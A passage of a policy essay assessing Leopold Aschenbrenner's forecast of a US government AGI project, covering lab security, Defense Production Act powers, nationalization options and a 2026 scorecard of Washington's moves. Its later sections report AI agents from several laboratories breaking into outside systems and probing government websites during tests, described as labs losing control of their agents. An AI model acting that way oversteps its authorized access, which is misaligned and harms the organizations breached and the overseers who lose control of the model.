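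This makes single digits look optimistic, though private companies would not necessarily do better, since they face the same spies with weaker tools. Harris and Harris, who want the government more deeply involved, point out that a national project would inherit the laboratories' supply chain. American data centres depend on key components made in China, some of which Chinese intelligence could use for spying or sabotage, and replacing them would take years. A merged project would also put the work of several companies in one place, so a single well-placed spy could do more damage unless managers kept the teams apart.

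### What secrecy costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the secrets their work requires, as the main way to protect methods. At their highest security level, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff could not work on the secrets from home, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Keeping teams apart slows research, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that compartmentalization is especially difficult in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

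Aschenbrenner replies that it is better to keep an advantage while moving at 90% speed than to move at full speed and have all of it stolen. That comparison assumes that everything leaks without strict security and that strict security slows research by only 10%. Suppose instead that China would get half of the new methods without strict security and a tenth with it. Strict security would then leave America with more methods of its own if it slowed research by less than about 44%. If China would get only a fifth of the methods without strict security, the break-even point falls to about 11%. The case for the harshest measures therefore depends on how much is leaking now, and there is no reliable public estimate of that.

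Aschenbrenner also argues that secrecy hindered the German bomb programme. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite might work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not. With no published American result to check against, the Germans turned to heavy water, a wrong path that he says doomed their programme. But strict compartments could also leave American researchers in Bothe's position, with an error that another team could have caught if it had seen their results.

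The rules Aschenbrenner recommends would also make it much harder for safety researchers to get advice from critics outside the laboratories. His own dispute with OpenAI was partly about a document he had shared with outside researchers. According to a former researcher quoted by Harris and Harris, laboratories already try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. A secret project would need some other way for its researchers to report danger.

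### State help without state command

Aschenbrenner is right that the laboratories need government help with security, but that need doesn't automatically justify a government project. He wants the laboratories to guard their secrets like the blueprints of the B-21 bomber or the Columbia-class submarine, both of which private contractors design and build under government security rules. The government could likewise vet AI researchers, test the laboratories' defences and share what it knows about foreign spies, while the companies kept directing the research.

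A security rule that applied to every laboratory could also fix the incentive problem Aschenbrenner identifies. A laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown to improve security falls behind rivals that don't, and one former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company expects at most a light penalty for poor security. The rule would remove much of that disadvantage without merging the laboratories.

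Aschenbrenner could answer that at the top security level, government help would become government control. A company would have little independence if the state decided whom it could employ, where its employees lived, which software they used and whether it could connect its best model to the internet. If it couldn't sell that model, it would also need someone else to fund the work. This is his strongest argument, but it applies to an all-out Chinese effort, and in 2024 he doubted that Beijing was making one. By his own account, the laboratories "only" have to stay ahead of Chinese espionage as it intensifies. Third-level security would protect against much of the present threat, and companies can probably reach it on their own.

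The problem with moving up one security level at a time is that the last steps are slow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that shielded buildings, cleared staff and separate supply chains can take years to arrange. If the US government waited for proof that China had made theft its top priority, it would probably be too late to put these in place.

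## Choosing a form of state control and its legal basis

Officials who accept the security argument could still choose among several degrees of control, most of them well short of The Project. The Cairo Review argues that the word "nationalization" hides the real decisions, such as who holds a model, who may use it and who decides when to release it. A government can take over some of those decisions without owning anything. AI policy researchers use the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual approach in which the state adds controls on private laboratories one at a time and takes ownership only if everything else fails.

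### Contracts, rules and shares

A contract gives the government a working AI model on its classified networks and lets it attach security conditions. It requires money and a willing seller, but no new law. Lockheed Martin, one of the companies Aschenbrenner takes as a model in *IV. The Project*, makes nearly three-quarters of its sales to the US government, so it can hardly refuse its main customer. OpenAI earns most of its money from businesses and consumers, and could refuse a defence contract it disliked. The government would gain similar influence over the AI laboratories only by becoming their main source of income, which helps explain why the plan needs trillions from Congress.

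Mandatory testing and security rules would bind companies that don't want government money. Regulators could license large training runs or post inspectors inside the laboratories, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The government would get early warning of dangerous abilities and the power to hold back a release. It has little existing authority to impose such rules, though. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on training and safety tests, but Trump rescinded it. Lasting rules would need an act of Congress.

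Aschenbrenner thinks regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly. In an intelligence explosion, he expects officials to face a new crisis every week. They might have to decide, for example, whether to delay a training run for three months when the safety tests are ambiguous and China may have stolen the weights. A regulator with enough staff and access could make that decision too, but it would find it much harder to make rival companies pool their chips or share their safety research.

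Owning a small stake in the company would give the government some influence, and owning a majority would give it control. A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over major decisions for little money, and the U.S. government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025. The government has also bought shares under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law on directing industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how the Pentagon used the act to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, which put the Pentagon on course to become the largest shareholder.

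The act doesn't explicitly authorize buying shares, and Congress may limit such purchases. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would keep the government's holding in any company below 15%. It would also allow a purchase only if the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, which would rule out buying shares in a leading AI laboratory.

Price is another obstacle. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*). At that valuation, a tenth of the company would cost $140 billion, more than four times what the Pentagon requested for all its DPA spending in fiscal 2027. The government could pay in other ways, as it did in 2025 when it converted Intel's subsidies into shares. But its majority stakes, such as the one in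 General Motors in 2009, have usually come from rescuing companies in trouble.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The DPA originally had seven titles, and Congress has kept three. The most relevant lost title is Title II, the power to requisition property, which expired on 30 June 1953, according to Levin's (2025) testimony to Congress.

| Title | What it lets the president do | Possible use in a national AI project |
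|---|---|---|
| I | Put government orders first, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities | Early access to models; chips and data-centre space |
| II (expired 1953) | Requisition property | Taking data centres or copies of weights |
| III | Offer loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Paying for power plants and chip factories |
| VII | Collect information and sponsor voluntary agreements between companies | Reports on training runs; cooperation between rival laboratories |

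Most of these powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, President Trump was still using Title III on 22 October. Presumably it had been extended again.

Title I of the Defense Production Act has the strongest powers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, examined them after the Pentagon threatened to use the act against that company. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week. Rozenshtein considers the government's power to have its orders filled first well established. With it, the government could get the same model as other customers, only sooner.

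The power to make a company accept a contract is much less certain. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that some federal agencies think this power covers products a company doesn't normally make. He thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had intended that. Government regulations also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

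So the strength of the government's case depends on whether it is asking for an existing product. If it demands a model without the company's rules on use, it could say the model is the same and only the terms have changed, while the company could say the rules are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad language slightly favours the government. A demand that the company retrain the model to remove its refusals would look far more like a request for a new product, and might also breach the First Amendment if courts treat training choices as a form of expression. Joel Dodge, a lawyer quoted by Courthouse News, points out that no president has used the act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe or to dictate its terms of service.

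These limits are a serious problem for The Project, which would need new research on the government's schedule. Title I also exempts employment contracts, so a president could order a laboratory to do the work but couldn't make its researchers stay.

The power to allocate goods may be more useful. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Directing chips to one national cluster would be closer to that precedent than directing research. The president would probably have to find that the chips were scarce and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The House bill would also require a declared emergency.

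The government can also use the act as a threat, and Baker notes that the possibility of an order is sometimes enough to get an agreement. A company that defies an order risks criminal penalties, so it would most likely obey under protest and ask a judge to intervene.

### A consortium that companies join voluntarily

Aschenbrenner predicts that the laboratories will merge "voluntarily", and his quotation marks suggest some pressure. He compares the merger with the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments required little, since the laboratories promised things like testing and kept their products, staff and owners. In a merger they would have to give up their independence.

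The government could begin with Title VII of the DPA, which lets it sponsor agreements between competitors that might otherwise break antitrust or contract law, as The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* explains. Trump invoked it for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that it is one of the few parts of the act with no expiry date. Laboratories could use such an agreement to share safety research or agree on a slower pace of development. But it would not transfer ownership, and the company furthest ahead would have the least reason to join.

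Harris and Harris produced the most developed plan for a partnership for Gladstone AI in 2025. They interviewed laboratory researchers, intelligence officers, constitutional lawyers and data-centre executives, and spoke to dozens of congressional offices. They conclude that if one department is to oversee a national project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy. The department has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security, but little with the machines that train modern AI. It could act through a group of federally funded research centres.

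Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some inside the government, did not expect the government to run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore leave the research to the laboratories and limit the government to broad supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Readers can't check how Harris and Harris chose these specialists. But officials have little reason to understate their own institutions' abilities, so their doubts deserve some weight. Those doubts count against Aschenbrenner's expectation that the government will be "at the helm", if that means managing the project in detail.

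Under the same plan, private investors would keep paying to make the models more capable, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight. Harris and Harris chose this split because the cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending for 2025, about $300 billion, already equalled almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. Congress might appropriate more money after a frightening demonstration of AI's power, but Harris and Harris think it would then be too late to build secure facilities.

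Investors would get their money back when the project found a model it could sell safely. The strictest security rules could delay such sales, and investors might wait longer for more valuable and dangerous models. Harris and Harris suggest tax breaks as a further incentive, but if the wait were long enough, the government would end up paying for the models too.

### Taking over a laboratory

A president who wanted to seize a laboratory outright would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to act must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that the commander-in-chief's authority did not extend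 to seizing private factories to settle a labour dispute.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. A president who seized an AI laboratory today would have to explain why Congress let the general requisition power lapse in 1953 and never restored it. Letting a power lapse is weaker evidence of Congress's opposition than refusing to grant it, so the laboratory would not be certain to win in court.

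A 1948 law on military service still gives the president a narrower power to take possession of a plant that refuses an order for goods Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. The law was written for factories that make articles and materials, and would be a poor fit for a general-purpose model used by millions of civilians. The safest route is a new statute, which a frightened Congress could pass quickly.

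Truman returned the mills after the ruling, less than two months after seizing them. An AI laboratory could not recover its position so easily, because officials could have copied its weights and learned its methods by the time a court ruled. A judge could order them to delete the files, but they would still know the methods.

Even in a lawful takeover, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market price, for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the government might have to pay for taking a laboratory's methods even if it didn't take over the company.

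The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* relays Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, or about $100 billion a year today. At that rate, buying OpenAI alone for $1.4 trillion would cost as much as 14 years of peak spending. The $100 billion figure is slightly low, since 0.4% of a $30 trillion economy is $120 billion, but the purchase would still equal nearly 12 years. Buying just over half the shares would cost about half as much. Either purchase would add no chips, and the government would still have to deal with Google, Anthropic and the other companies.

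Pooling the country's chips would give a single project more computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national project could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, if it spent at the Apollo program's rate and brought the chips together. That is about ten times the increase in compute that Aschenbrenner thought plausible by then. But the government could get most of this gain by renting or allocating chips, without buying the companies that use them.

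### Making the knowledge secret by law

Congress could also control the research itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing atomic weapons and producing their fuel secret without any official having to classify it. Lawyers call this principle "born secret", and it covers even the discoveries of private scientists who have never worked for the government. A similar law for AI could cover every laboratory's most important methods, whoever owned it.

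Courts have never fully settled whether such a rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the question.

Congress would also struggle to define which AI methods to cover. In 1946, most Americans who knew how to make an atomic bomb had learned it on a government project. AI methods come from private companies and universities in many countries, and an improvement that helps train a dangerous model may also make an ordinary translation program cheaper. A broad definition would require much of the software industry to get clearances, but a narrow one might miss the next breakthrough.

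The 1946 act also gave the government ownership of nuclear fuel and the plants that produced it, and Congress did not let companies own reactors until 1954. Aschenbrenner argues that private business can flourish after a government project, citing Boeing, which used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner, and civilian nuclear power. But no private nuclear power industry existed in 1946, so no existing business had to stop. A similar eight-year wait could ruin an AI company that depends on selling models to pay for its computing contracts.

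### Whether the researchers would stay

A government with the legal authority to take over an AI lab could still lose the people it needs. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a leading laboratory, describes how that might happen. The knowledge of a few researchers can decide whether a company leads or falls behind. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich, so higher pay may not keep them.

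In jhallard's invented scenario, the government first compels a laboratory to hand over its current model, which competitors overtake within a few months. It then forces the laboratory to retrain a newer model. Staff stop working late and begin writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and the laboratory has to reorganize. Investors notice, which makes it harder for the laboratory to raise money for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government steps in with loan guarantees and demands board seats in return. Security clearances then divide the staff, and work slows further. By the end, the government controls a laboratory that has fallen behind its rivals.

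The scenario depends on other laboratories staying free to hire the people who leave. If The Project merged all the leading American laboratories, researchers would have fewer places to go, though they could still retire or move abroad. Some might want to join. The scientists at Los Alamos accepted isolation and censorship because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, and Aschenbrenner appeals to a similar sense of duty. But security rules could exclude willing researchers. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of the leading researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, who would have trouble passing the vetting that Aschenbrenner recommends.

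Researchers' resignations would do less damage if the government took over later. In 2026 people still direct most AI research, and losing a few of them could slow a laboratory for months. Once AI systems did nearly all of the research, a government could lose many researchers without slowing down. This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for starting early, although the security measures he proposes would still take years to build.

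### Whether a Manhattan Project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner regards some form of The Project as inevitable. "Soft Nationalization" argues that a single merged effort is unlikely. American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and would be reluctant to end it. Several laboratories belong to companies worth trillions of dollars that have built their long-term plans around AI, so their owners would fight a merger in the courts and in Congress. The government could also get most of the security it wants through inspections, clearances and board seats. An article in the Cairo Review likewise argues that formal takeover will remain an option for a crisis.

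Aschenbrenner's forecast is so vague that the same events could fulfil both predictions. The clearest test is whether several American laboratories still compete to build the most capable model or a single project builds it with everyone's chips.

Another argument against inevitability is that states usually buy the general inputs to military technology on the open market and keep the last steps of building a weapon secret. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet no government created a Manhattan Project to control electricity. Anyone may study jet engines, but the plans for a B-2 bomber are classified. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees nearly the whole chain, from fuel to warhead.

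Aschenbrenner's account of "unhobbling" gives this argument some support. By his own figures, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software repairs, while Devin, an AI coding agent, solved 14 to 23% with tools and instructions built around such a model. If a model needs that much added to it to be useful, an army could buy the model commercially, as one customer among many, and keep its own tools, data and plans secret.

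There are also historical examples on the other side. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats the small role of the state in AI as a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where governments were closely involved. Each new generation of models also needs less outside equipment to serve as a weapon. An AI system that can write its own tools, find weaknesses in a network and attack it needs little else, and the hacking incidents of 2026 suggest that models are approaching that point, at least in hacking.

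Boeing can sell airliners to anyone and stealth fighters only to the government because they are different machines. An AI laboratory's best model, by contrast, may use the same weights to write advertisements and to break into networks, and a thief could remove the safeguards that separate the civilian product from the weapon. The government could leave ordinary uses to the market, but it would still want to control where the weights are kept.

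## Measuring how far Washington has moved towards a government project

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn grave around 2026 or 2027, and The Project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026, the government still has two years to start it, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. But he described the steps in enough detail to check how many of them officials have taken.

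Frightening demonstrations and official calls for a Manhattan Project are the two of the seven steps that come before The Project. The other five describe The Project itself: merged laboratories, a secure site for their core researchers, trillions of dollars from Congress, intelligence agencies guarding the weights, and a public chain of command from the government down to the people building the models. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, because he does not want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was kept even from the vice-president.

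Most of the evidence shows only partial progress. A signed order that covers part of a step is a fair test for "partly met", since agencies often fail to carry out orders. Speeches and leaked ideas don't count because they require too little commitment.

### Manhattan Projects in name

The first official call for a Manhattan Project came earlier than Aschenbrenner expected. In November 2024, five months after the essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan-style programme to reach AGI. It wanted Congress to pay for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would have stayed separate, and to give their orders the highest priority under the DPA. Congress did not set up the programme. A year later, in its annual report, the commission asked for stronger export controls and a single body to run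 both export controls and sanctions, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *The Week of Nov 24 2025* (2025).

In January 2025 Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres in the United States. The New Atlantis said it looked like a step towards Aschenbrenner's project. Its planned spending of roughly $100 billion a year matched his figure for peak spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but the money was private. The $725 billion that four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 is about 2.4% of a $30 trillion economy, six times the share either programme took at its peak. Not all of that goes on AI or stays in the country, but Congress has much less reason to appropriate trillions while investors are this willing to pay.

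In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research in fields such as fusion and materials. Harris and Harris had named the department as the most likely overseer of a national AGI project, so the mission may give it useful practice. But Genesis is a programme for using AI in science. It gives the department no authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and an executive order can't appropriate money.

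### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The government has come closest to commandeering an AI laboratory in a dispute over contract terms. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic responded by suing the government.

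The two measures contradict each other, since a government invokes the DPA when it can't do without a supplier and declares a supply-chain risk when it thinks it must avoid one. ExoBrain, a weekly newsletter, points out another contradiction. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons already requires senior approval, rigorous testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and Anthropic's limits largely match it. If the directive is enough, the limits were redundant and the Pentagon had little to gain by fighting them. If officials meant to go beyond the directive, that matters far more than one contract.

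The quarrel shows that Washington will coerce an AI company, which many people doubted in 2024. It is weaker evidence for The Project than it looks, because a government assembling a national team would have tried to bring the company in. Officials instead wanted freedom to use a finished model, and tried to push the company out of defence work when they didn't get it.

Trump later wrote a remedy into general policy. In June he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, vendors now need the government's approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This gives the state real control over a private product, but only after the company has built and sold it.

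### The order on models like Mythos

Anthropic at first kept Mythos from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration drafted an order that would have invited companies to show such models to the government before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

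He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony. It gives the government 30 days to review a model, less than some in the industry had expected. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies still choose whether to take part, and that the final text forbids officials to treat the review as a licence or clearance requirement. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* calls the companies "voluntold". It also reports that the NSA will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. The earliest deadlines were for the government's own defences. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists measures to secure national security systems and the Pentagon's networks as due by 2 July.

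The government did use compulsion against one model that month. It imposed export restrictions on Anthropic because of possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company temporarily closed access to the model, according to a Russian summary of reporting by The Information. If this is right, officials who were worried enough could already interrupt the release of a leading model without a national project.

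NSPM-11 also contains the closest match to the security measures in the essays. Trump directed agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). A news digest, AI Brief's *White House orders faster AI adoption across national security agencies* (2026), adds that he called for high-security computing facilities for future systems and a reserve of outside experts. Both would be useful to The Project. But the memorandum is mostly about getting AI into service. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts faster adoption first, including military use of the best commercial and open-source technology, though a state can use open models for routine work and still lock up the strongest ones.

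### Frightening demonstrations and a mild response

The demonstrations that Aschenbrenner predicted came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests with faulty settings (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites too. The Information also reported break-ins by models from Google and Meta.

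Aschenbrenner thought a terrifying demonstration, such as AI "autonomously hacking critical systems", would convince officials that AI was a decisive military technology. These incidents come fairly close to that example, but officials seem to have drawn a different lesson. In each case the laboratory had lost control of its own agents, and no foreign power was involved. People who hear that agents have escaped from a test will want better tests and closer supervision, and may not think of weapons at all. A Chinese attack with the same tools would probably have frightened Washington in the way he expected.

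The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. He signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, about eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Congress took less time to appropriate trillions of dollars in the spring of 2020, the precedent Aschenbrenner relies on. The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

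On 3 December officials and the signatories set deadlines for these promises. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The controls are meant partly to keep models from entering outside systems in unexpected ways, a direct response to the summer's incidents. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also reports that officials repeated their view that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat", which suggests that they are not about to take over the industry.

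In October, Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Clayton is to plan responses to AI-enabled threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The choice of an intelligence chief fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the national security state would take an interest. But Trump's description of the Force sounds more like consultation than command. He said it would reach out to consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

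The Justice Department followed in November with its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI, including cases of misuse by foreign states. Under its founding memo, the task force also advises on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said "American innovators" would continue to power the technology's development, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

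### Shares in the laboratories

Public ownership of AI companies has meanwhile gained support in both parties. On 5 June, the day he signed NSPM-11, Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out. By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading company give the government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). The libertarian R Street Institute objected to government control of any kind. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for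 embracing what they had called socialism under Biden.

A gift of 5% of OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the valuation the company sought in September, but it would not let the government choose training runs or reassign researchers. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and it might find $70 billion a reasonable price for giving the government a financial interest in its success. Owning part of the laboratories may even make the government less willing to restrain them. So these proposals do little to fulfil Aschenbrenner's forecast unless the shares come with voting control or a veto.

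### Public ownership for other reasons

Voters want the government more involved. In a survey reported in Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026), 69% supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half considered competing with China that important. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

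These voters would probably dislike The Project as Aschenbrenner describes it, since its purpose is to build superintelligence quickly and before China does. They might accept its security rules and public chain of command. Support for taking half a company's stock could shrink once opponents campaigned against it, and questions about a wealth fund don't measure whether people want officials to run a laboratory.

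On the left, the case for nationalization starts from wealth and jobs. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, written for the news site Zeteo, Ackerman (2026) agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that private executives can't be trusted with it. He calls the executives "oligarchs" who threaten people's jobs and freedom. He also suspects that their warnings of extinction may be meant to inflate share prices, so he is much less sure than Aschenbrenner that AI is as powerful as its makers claim.

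Ackerman's main example is a bill Anthropic has drafted, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for banning a product doesn't legalize the harm below it. His more serious objection is that people outside the laboratories can't tell whether the companies are building something lethal or committing fraud. Audits the companies arrange for themselves won't fully solve that problem, whatever the Accord achieves.

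People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) makes an electoral argument for nationalization, recommending it to Democratic presidential candidates as an answer to the cost of living. In a poll its writer commissioned, large majorities of Democratic voters supported public ownership of health care and the electricity grid, and a slight majority supported it for railways. For AI, supporters far outnumbered opponents, but many voters may have been undecided. Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) makes the same recommendation.

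In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, the business professor Kim Sung-jae describes advocates whose precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority rather than the Manhattan Project. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy government factories on the Tennessee River and lease the dam that powered them. Congress turned him down and eventually created a public power company, whose electricity helped the region grow. The advocates want a similar public role in computing power and data. The two precedents are connected, since the Tennessee Valley Authority later supplied power to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. But a public utility exists to sell a service cheaply to everyone, whereas The Project would at first withhold its best systems from nearly everyone.

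### The score so far

| Step in the forecast | Record by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations | Agents from several laboratories broke into outside systems | Met |
| Grave mood, calls for a Manhattan Project | An advisory commission asked for one in 2024; Trump still resists slowing the companies | Partly met |
| Merged laboratories | They still compete | Unmet |
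| Secure site for the core researchers | High-security computing planned for government use; researchers work where they did | Unmet |
| Trillions from Congress | Private companies pay for the clusters | Unmet |
| Intelligence agencies guard the weights | Trump has ordered agencies to protect models and data centres | Partly met |
| Public chain of command | Named officials plan for threats but direct no laboratory | Partly met |

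The last score is generous. Clayton holds a Senate-confirmed post and is publicly known, but the chain of command does not extend into the laboratories. Mergers have only been discussed. The Information reports that Altman has told his staff about three ways control of advanced AI might develop, one of which would combine the large laboratories or put them under a common body. Dubach made a similar tally in May 2026 and found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no use of the DPA for such a project. He called his verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later. More than six months later, after the break-ins in between, all three findings are unchanged.

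Aschenbrenner could compare the Accord and the Force to the uranium committee, which had done very little by 1940, more than a year before the full Manhattan Project effort began. Officials have now learned who the companies are, found someone to put in charge, and established that they can restrict a model when they need to. But the comparison fits nearly any amount of delay, because committees that never lead to a crash programme look the same in their first year.

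The other reading is that Washington prefers to let the companies police themselves and will continue to. Trump rejected one text in May because it might slow the companies, and the one he signed rules out licensing. The summer's break-ins gave him as good a reason for tougher action as he is likely to get without a disaster, but he chose another voluntary agreement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering giving the Accord legal force. That would be a real change of policy, but towards regulation, which Aschenbrenner considers inadequate for an intelligence explosion.

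The second reading fits the record better, with one large exception. Washington is relaxed about how companies develop AI but quite forceful about its own access to the results, as its treatment of Anthropic showed. It may never want to run a laboratory, because it can get the models it needs by contract and leave the cost and the blame with the companies.

November's elections make a change of course harder to predict. Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate the AI companies, and Democratic voters like public ownership. The new majorities would probably be reluctant to give this president trillions of dollars for a military AI programme. But Congress was also divided in March 2020, and it passed Trump's Covid spending within days once members were frightened enough, which they were not after the break-ins of 2026.

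## Libertarian objections to state ownership: innovation, knowledge and property

Washington's preference for contracts over ownership is closer to what libertarians want than The Project is, but many of them think the government has already gone too far. They object to the order that took an Anthropic model off the market in June 2026 and to talk of public shares in the laboratories. Aschenbrenner shares some of their instincts. He says he would "almost never" recommend heavy government involvement in technology, and that he held the same view of AGI until he joined a laboratory. Dubach describes this as a libertarian presumption against state action with one exception, for civilian technology that becomes a weapon of mass destruction. Classical liberals also allowed exceptions, as when Walter Bagehot accepted the Bank of England as a lender of last resort.

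Aschenbrenner expects a "true libertarian" to disagree with The Project, but he thinks officials will treat superintelligence as a weapon anyway. The libertarian objections therefore apply more to his recommendation than to his forecast.

### What a planner can't know

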